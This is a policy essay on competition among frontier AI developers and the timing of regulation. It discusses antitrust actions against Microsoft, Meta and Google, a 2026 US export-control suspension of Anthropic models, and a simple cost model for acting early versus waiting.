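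Software developers seem to switch between AI models. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. New models gained customers quickly, their use levelled off within weeks, and many apps used several models at once. But OpenRouter's customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy, so other businesses probably switch less. The study is also old for such a fast-moving market. Nobody seems to have published anything on chatbot users comparable to Allcott and colleagues' experiment with Google and Bing.

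The cost of competing is the strongest sign that the group of leading developers will stay small. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that level, revenue would take about 13 years to match the commitments, although it had grown by about 47% in a single quarter. Few newcomers could raise such sums. But high costs do not protect a leader from rivals that have already raised the money, and they can ruin a company whose sales fall short.

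AI that speeds up AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leading developer's tools let it do 18 months of ordinary research in a year, while its closest rival does 15 months' worth. The lead then grows by three months every year without any illegal conduct. The rival may keep pace if it can buy access to the leader's best model. But developers hold some models back. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in December 2026 that they were testing unreleased models. The close results among the leaders suggest that no company has yet built a large lead this way.

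### Distribution looks more like the old cases

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once or twice a month, so Gemini is probably well behind ChatGPT. But the second-place product is still growing quickly, which shows that the market has not tipped to a single company.

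Gemini's growth may also show how much distribution matters. Google can put its assistant on Android phones and in Chrome, where a start-up would have to pay for placement, if it could get it at all. Meta has a similar advantage. It said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse agent within a month and a half. Neither company's figures separate the effect of placement from that of product quality. Judge Mehta was worried enough about placement to apply his limits on Google's contracts to Gemini.

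So far, people can install several assistants and choose among them for each question. Personal agents could make that less common. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. After a year, such an agent may have learned which invoices its user pays immediately, which meetings she declines and how she writes to her boss. A rival's agent would have none of this information, even if it ran on a better model. To switch, she would have to reconnect her accounts and spend weeks correcting the new agent's mistakes, which is much more work than changing a search engine.

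OpenAI launched Dots only in September 2026, so there has been little time to see whether users become locked in. If they do, the first agent a person sets up could matter as much as the default search engine on a phone, and for longer.

### What competition authorities have done

| Action | Opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK review of Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | Closed in March 2025 for lack of jurisdiction | 15 months |
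| US study of three AI partnerships | January 2024 | Report in January 2025 | 12 months |
| Italian case on Meta AI in WhatsApp | July 2025 | Interim order in December 2025 | 5 months |
| EU case on rival assistants in WhatsApp | December 2025 | Interim order in June 2026 | 6 months |
| EU case on Google's use of publishers' content | December 2025 | No known decision by December 2026 | 12 months so far |
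| DMA, cloud services | November 2025 | Amazon and Microsoft designated in December 2026 | 13 months |
| DMA, rival assistants on Android | January 2026 | Specification decision in July 2026 | Under 6 months |

These authorities have moved faster than in most platform cases, but mainly by taking smaller steps. None of the actions in the table has yet produced a final finding that a company broke competition law.

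The British review shows how a partnership can fall outside merger control. The CMA can examine a deal that raises a company's control over another business from one legal level to a higher one. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* explains that the CMA concluded Microsoft had held "material influence", the lowest level, since 2019. It was too late to review that step. To reach the next level, Microsoft would have had to be able to set OpenAI's policy by itself, but OpenAI had made deals that did not suit Microsoft, including one to add ChatGPT features to Google Drive.

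The CMA therefore never tested its concerns about competition, including whether Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models and whether other sellers of AI computing would suffer if they could not win OpenAI as a customer. Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, warned that the decision did not give the partnership a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

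The partnership loosened during the review. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. In January 2025, the companies announced that OpenAI could buy computing power elsewhere in some circumstances, though Microsoft kept the right to match new offers. Macfarlanes suggests that the investigation may have prompted some of these changes. But Microsoft had already told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, which gave both companies a reason to look for other suppliers.

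The FTC report was a study, and its staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The report made the contracts' main terms public, which might help a later case, but did not change them.

The case over publishers concerns articles and videos that Google uses for its AI products. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers may have to give up traffic from ordinary search, and few can do without that traffic. The Commission is also examining whether Google uses YouTube videos to train its models while preventing rival developers from doing the same. If a remedy took the usual 45 months, it would arrive in late 2029.

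### The WhatsApp order

The Commission has moved much faster over WhatsApp than over publishers' content. On 15 October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar rival AI assistants from the connection that businesses use to exchange messages with WhatsApp users. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant there. After the Commission objected, Meta let rivals back in from March for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

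This repeats what Apple did when it allowed outside payments and charged 27% on them, but this time the Commission settled the price. On 9 June 2026, it gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before the ban, when access was free. An outsider can check those terms easily, and Meta does not have to build anything new. Teresa Ribera made this point when she announced the order, and said that slow action in earlier technology markets might have let dominant companies become too entrenched to challenge (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

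Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that European businesses pay for (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a reasonable objection to permanent free access, but a weaker one to a temporary order, because Meta had chosen the earlier terms itself.

Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument has some merit for ChatGPT, which gained its large audience mostly through its own app and website. Smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which Ribera mentioned, have fewer ways to reach people.

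The order came nearly eight months after Meta announced the ban and almost five months after it took effect. It lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of how the appeal had gone or whether rivals had regained users, so the order's effect on competition is still unknown.

Italy's competition authority had acted earlier. It first investigated the prominent place that Meta gave its own assistant in WhatsApp, then suspended the terms that excluded rivals. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reports that the authority closed the case in June 2026 because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy two months before. A national authority can evidently act before the Commission, but its order protects competitors in only one country.

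### The Digital Markets Act reaches AI sideways

The DMA has no category for AI models, so the Commission has used duties that apply to older services. In July 2026, it told Google how to let rival assistants use the Android functions that Gemini uses. If Gemini can be started by voice and act inside other apps, a rival that can only answer questions in its own app is a much weaker product, however good its model. Opening these functions could matter more than adding a choice screen.

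Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are on the list of regulated services even though neither met the size thresholds. Individual users are hard to count because most cloud customers are businesses with large contracts, so the Commission had to investigate the companies' market position instead. It opened the investigations on 18 November 2025 and sent both companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). Both have until June 2027 to comply, 19 months after the investigations began.

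The cloud providers will have to let customers move data out continuously and switch between software services offered through their clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's other duties suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with the industry's problems. An AI developer that moves its data may also still have to rewrite its software for different chips.

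The Act covers virtual assistants, which it defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. None of the 23 services on the list at the end of 2025 was in this category. An agent that books a hotel fits the definition well, unlike a chatbot that only writes answers. The Commission may therefore find it easier to regulate assistants as they become more capable.

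### Which remedies could work for AI?

| Past remedy | Possible AI version | Condition already present | Condition still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice screen | Pick an assistant on a phone or in office software | Good alternatives that people know | A chance to try them before choosing |
| Data portability | Move chats and preferences to another assistant | Rivals that can make use of the data | An easy way to reconnect accounts |
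| Interoperability | Give rivals access to a model or a platform | Existing prices and terms to copy | A reliable test for worse service |
| Structural separation | Split cloud businesses from model businesses | Some developers are already separate companies | Evidence that simpler rules would fail |

A choice screen for AI assistants has better prospects than the screens for search engines had. Those screens mainly helped people who already wanted an alternative, and many Android users already know ChatGPT. But ChatGPT would probably benefit most, and it already has more users than any start-up could expect to attract. A screen could even increase the best-known assistant's lead, as Allcott and colleagues found it might for Google, unless people first spent a week or two using another one.

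Few people have used the DMA's tools for moving data, but chat histories may be more useful to a rival than old posts or purchases. A language model can learn a user's preferences from her old conversations, even if another company stored them in an unfamiliar format. The permissions that let an agent read her email or pay her bills are harder to move, because each bank and email provider would have to accept the new agent, and some of them will have their own agents to promote.

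An order to give rivals access to a leading model is less urgent while several developers sell comparable ones, and it would be hard to enforce. Engineers could check Microsoft's compliance by testing whether its documents matched the messages that Windows computers sent, but a model's answers vary from one request to the next, so a developer could give a rival slower or slightly worse service and blame heavy demand. The order would have to set a price, and the authority would have to measure speed and quality continuously. Access to WhatsApp is simpler to order because Meta had already offered it on known terms, and more urgent because no other model or app can substitute for access to WhatsApp's users.

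A cloud company that also develops models has a conflict of interest like AT&T's before its breakup. When chips are scarce, renting them to other developers leaves fewer for its own researchers. But developers can choose among several clouds, while a long-distance carrier had only one local telephone company in each area.

Making Amazon or Microsoft sell its shares in a developer would be much simpler than separating Google's cloud from Gemini, which Google developed itself. But even after a sale, the developer would still have its spending commitments and its software written for particular chips. A ban on such investments could also weaken competition, because cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic when the FTC studied them. Without that money, Google might have had fewer serious rivals.

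An authority could deal with part of the conflict through narrower rules that ban exclusivity and limit how long a developer must keep buying from its investor. These rules resemble the contract remedies that the EU evaluation rated fully effective.

It would be harder to stop a cloud company's own model team from using a partner's secrets. According to the FTC, at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Enforcing a rule against this would require a body with access to both companies' systems, such as the technical committees in the Microsoft and Google cases.

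## Is it better to intervene early in frontier AI or to wait?

The best time to intervene depends on whether a late rule could still reduce the harm. Limits on exclusive contracts between cloud companies and AI developers could do some good even if they came several years late, but a ban on publishing a dangerous model would be useless once someone had published it.

The platform cases support acting early where customers could become dependent on one company, provided that the rule is cheap and easy to change. They offer little guidance on accidents and misuse, which are the main concern of many people who want early AI rules.

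### What can a later order undo?

| Harm | Example | Could a later order undo it? | Do platform remedies provide evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices or exclusion | A phone maker charges rival assistants too much for access | Partly | Yes |
| Entrenched dependence | A company runs its business through one developer's agents | With difficulty | Yes |
| Published model weights | Anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks | No | No |
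| Severe accident or misuse | An attack shuts down hospitals | No | No |

A court can lower an unfair price. It can also award damages for some past losses, as a Swedish court did for PriceRunner's owner. But these orders come too late for a rival that has already gone out of business.

Dependence is harder to undo because customers have to act too. A regulator can make a company hand over a user's records, but the user still has to set up another agent and get used to it. Choice screens moved few people away from Google. Changing the default moved more, but it left some with a product they liked less.

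A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. A court could make the developer take the file off its website, but it could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

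Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Most people will use the model for ordinary work, and a free model gives businesses an alternative to the leading developers. A ban on publishing could therefore reduce misuse but worsen exclusion and dependence.

After a severe accident, a government can only prevent a repeat and compensate the survivors. Microsoft's delays in Europe are not evidence of how likely a model is to cause such an accident, or of whether a licence would prevent it.

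### How the US government stopped two models in a day

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had unveiled days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

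The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)). Fable 5 became widely available again. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

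The ban lasted 18 days, while Microsoft and Apple each took more than three and a half years to give competitors a workable remedy. Anthropic only had to switch off a service it ran itself. It did not have to document anything, agree on a price or win customers back for a rival, which are the slow parts of restoring competition.

Stopping a model does not undo what people have already done with it. If someone had used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software on 11 June, they would still have known about it on 13 June. The order worked only because Anthropic had not released the model's weights.

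It is hard to tell whether the ban prevented any harm. ABC News reports that the ban followed a warning from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it said the government had not explained its concern in any detail in its letter.

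The legal basis was weak too. Ten days earlier, a presidential order had set up a voluntary review of new models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the administration could not have created a licensing system without a statute authorising it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether export rules fit the case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

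On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the voluntary review now works like a licence. In October, he wrote in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) that the government had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

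A government can stop a hosted model very quickly, but doing it well takes preparation. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent process set out in law. Congress could write that process now and leave the decision about any particular model until there is evidence against that model.

### What theory says about timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in 1980. A government can easily change a technology's course while the technology is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that control requires technical skill, administrative capacity and political support as well as legal authority.

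The platform cases illustrate the risk of waiting, and California's attempt to regulate AI illustrates the risk of intervening early. In 2024, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its strong R1 system. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use this case to show how quickly a fixed threshold can become obsolete.

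In 1984, Frank Easterbrook, an American antitrust scholar who soon became a federal judge, made an influential case for restraint. He wanted antitrust law to minimise the total cost of letting harmful conduct go unpunished, condemning or deterring good conduct, and running the legal system (International Center for Law & Economics' *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*). He thought that wrongly condemning good conduct was usually a worse mistake than tolerating harmful conduct, because a monopoly's high prices eventually attract competitors, while a precedent against a useful practice stops every other company from using it too.

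The error-cost argument for waiting rests on the premises that markets correct themselves and that bad precedents outlast market power. Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust Error Costs*, describes it as a rationale for a bias against enforcement. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, rejects both premises.

The platform record is mixed on whether competition eventually erodes a dominant company's position. TikTok became a serious competitor to Meta without help from a court, but Windows still ran on 92% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors in 2006, eight years after the US government sued Microsoft. Even when competition does arrive, it can come too late for a company that needs customers this year.

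Wrong prohibitions do not always last either. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking, but court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions. The ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and strong reasons to fight it. Easterbrook's concern is more serious for small companies. If a start-up never launches because it cannot afford a licence, nobody campaigns on its behalf.

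His argument depends on competition repairing the damage, so it does not apply to severe harms, such as an attack on a hospital, that new competitors cannot reverse.

Economists give a different reason to wait. When a decision is hard to reverse and more information is on the way, being able to decide later has value. Suppose a licensing agency would cost 100 to set up, with no way to recover the money, and is equally likely to prevent harm worth 150 or 60. Creating it now would prevent 105 on average, a gain of 5. If the government instead waits a year to learn which figure is right, and creates the agency only if it is 150, the average gain is half of 50, or 25. Waiting is therefore better unless the harm done during that year exceeds 20.

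*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, applies this reasoning but cautions, drawing on earlier research, that waiting preserves a real option only if the decision-maker can still act later and its possible losses are limited. In a platform market, acting later becomes harder as customers come to depend on the platform. Once a developer has published dangerous weights, a government can neither withdraw the model nor limit the losses.

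*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle in international law could, in theory, require governments to regulate AI while scientists still disagree about the danger. It criticizes opponents of regulation for using this disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

A strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid any activity until someone proved it safe. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. The EU's version is more reasonable because it weighs the drawbacks of a rule against the drawbacks of having none.

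Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not stop research elsewhere, and that advanced AI could also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. These are good objections to banning AI research, but they are much weaker against a duty to test models, which would preserve most of the benefits.

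### What people want governments to do now

Some people want governments to slow AI development itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two recent examples: the AI Futures Project's proposals for US regulation and "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Others want a legal check before release. The Civitas Institute, a research centre in Texas, calls on Congress to create a mandatory vetting process and to improve the government's ability to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. The Center for American Progress wants clear requirements for frontier models and suggests that the president may need temporary power to restrict a model. The Center would make the government disclose its actions and let the courts review them.

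The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool. It prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access to their models since 2024.

The June ban makes that fear more credible, because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. But it also weakens the case against a statute, because the government imposed the ban even though Congress had not created a licensing system. A statute with published standards and a right of appeal might limit political misuse better than having no statute.

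Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between these camps. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when protecting existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

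Kapoor and Narayanan argued against restricting models in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They are most sceptical of measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies for other people's misuse and bypass normal lawmaking. The June ban came later and arguably did all three.

Their practical objection is that AI capabilities spread despite restrictions. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. If a restriction delays the spread by only that long, they argue, governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. That includes testing the computer systems of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders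 for synthetic DNA.

This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone. But a few months could matter a lot if defenders use them to repair their software. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing before release could give defenders time. They also acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for companies or hospitals to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives governments more time to deal with job losses than with cyberattacks.

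Building resilience is also a form of early intervention, although the burden falls on governments and public services rather than AI companies. A government that postpones rules for developers without preparing its hospitals has accepted the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little so far.

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which a government avoids heavy regulation for now but spends almost without limit on the staff, information and legal powers it might need later. Their best argument is that these take years to build. Even the technical committee in the Google search case, backed by a court order, could not start properly until almost four months after the final judgment.

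The weak point of waiting is that somebody has to recognise when the danger has become serious enough, and companies will dispute that judgement. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. For example, a government might require stricter security once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. Such rules settle part of the dispute in advance, as long as the test measures the ability that matters.

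### A simple model of the choice

These arguments fit into a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the harm occurs. If it does, it costs A before a remedy takes effect and H afterwards, and the remedy undoes a share r of H. An early rule costs k whether or not the harm would have occurred, and prevents a share e of all the harm. The average costs are:

- Waiting: p(A + (1 − r)H)
- Acting early: k + p(1 − e)(A + H)

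If A = 50, H = 100, r = 0.4, k = 20 and e = 0.6, waiting costs p × (50 + 60), or 110p. Acting early costs 20 + p × 0.4 × 150, or 20 + 60p. The two are equal when 50p = 20, so acting early is better if p exceeds 0.40.

In general, the threshold is k ÷ (e(A + H) − rH), where e(A + H) is the harm that the rule prevents and rH is the harm that a later remedy would have undone.

| What changes | Early action wins if p exceeds |
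|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Enforcement is faster (A = 20) | about 0.63 |
| Nothing can be undone (r = 0) | about 0.22 |
| The early rule costs twice as much (k = 40) | 0.80 |
| The early rule prevents less harm (e = 0.4) | 1.00 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI. The EU evaluation rated 42% of remedies fully effective, but that is not an estimate of r, and its closeness to 0.4 is a coincidence. The 42% is a share of cases, and a remedy could fully achieve a modest aim while undoing very little of the harm.

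Faster enforcement makes waiting more attractive, so opponents of early AI rules should want competition authorities to have more staff and stronger interim powers. The last row shows a problem for supporters of early rules, since a rule that prevents only 40% of the harm does no better than waiting, even when the harm is certain.

Under this model, people who agree on the facts about platforms can still disagree about catastrophes. Suppose the later harm is 10,000 instead of 100 and nobody can undo any of it. With the other numbers unchanged, early action is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds about 0.3%. But if developers in other countries would release similar AI models anyway, the rule might prevent only 1% of the harm, and the threshold would rise to about 20%. The case for early action then depends on whether the rule would work, which Kapoor and Narayanan question.

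The model assumes that a government with an early rule never uses a later remedy, which biases it against early action. If the remedy also undoes 40% of whatever later harm the rule failed to prevent, the original threshold falls from 0.40 to about 0.30. The model also treats k as a fixed cost, which biases it toward early action because a bad rule can stay in force for decades.

It also leaves out the chance to learn more before deciding. Suppose p is 0.5, so that acting now costs 50 on average and waiting costs 55. If the government could spend 2 on a test that reliably showed whether the harm was coming, it would introduce the rule only when needed. When the harm is coming, the rule and the remaining harm together cost 80, so the average cost with the test is 2 + 0.5 × 80 = 42, less than either acting now or waiting. If the result arrives only after the first 25 units of harm, the average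 cost rises to 49.5, which removes almost all of the test's advantage over acting now.

### Between a licence and doing nothing

| Measure | Where it already applies to AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and publication duties | EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Some incidents may go unreported |
| Testing before release | Required of some developers by the EU AI Act; voluntary government tests in the US | Tests miss things |
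| Merger review | General merger law | Partnerships can fall outside it |
| Interim measures | EU and Italian competition law | The authority may be wrong |
| Portability | Digital Markets Act, for listed services | Few people use it |
| Expiry or review dates | EU AI Act (reviews) | Companies can wait for the rule to end |

Reporting duties are the most common choice so far. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks. The code of practice under the EU AI Act calls for more detail, including a report on how each model complies with the company's safety framework. Companies must send some of these documents to the regulator.

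The burden on companies can be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if managing such risks is part of their job.

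How well a reporting duty works depends on its definitions. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines several incidents from 2026 and warns that a narrow reading of the Act could let similar ones go unreported. Laws that cover only models trained with a certain amount of computing power can also miss models, because a developer can improve a model after training without crossing the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using such thresholds only to decide which models need a closer look.

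Testing would have helped the government in June, but perhaps not enough. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way around them, so a clean test result does not prove that a model is safe. The government also needs to decide in advance which results would justify blocking a release.

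Merger review addresses a different risk, that one company buys its future competitors or ties them to itself. Reviewing a deal before it closes avoids having to undo it years later, as the FTC tried to do with Instagram. But Britain could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under its merger rules. Requiring companies to notify authorities of large investments tied to cloud spending would fill part of this gap without banning any deal.

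Interim measures suit cases where an authority can restore earlier terms, as the Commission did with Meta and WhatsApp. The June ban was also temporary, but the government imposed it immediately and without explaining its concern in detail. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

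Portability is easiest to provide when engineers design it into a product from the start, as Microsoft's trouble documenting its protocols years later suggests. An AI company could specify how users export their agent's records and instructions before millions of people depend on the agent. The benefit may be small, since few people have used the Digital Markets Act's data-transfer tools, but adding the function early takes little work.

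An expiry date limits the damage from a bad early rule. If it halves the rule's cost in the model from 20 to 10 without making the rule less effective, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The EU AI Act takes a milder approach, scheduling reviews and allowing some of its details to be updated. But Winter and Bullock point out that its core definitions are fixed, including the choice to regulate models rather than the companies that make them.

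When a rule has an expiry date, a company can gain by delaying compliance, as Google can with its duty to share search data. A temporary AI rule could avoid this by not counting time when a company fails to comply, so that it would last longest for the companies that resisted it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide suggests this approach for Google.
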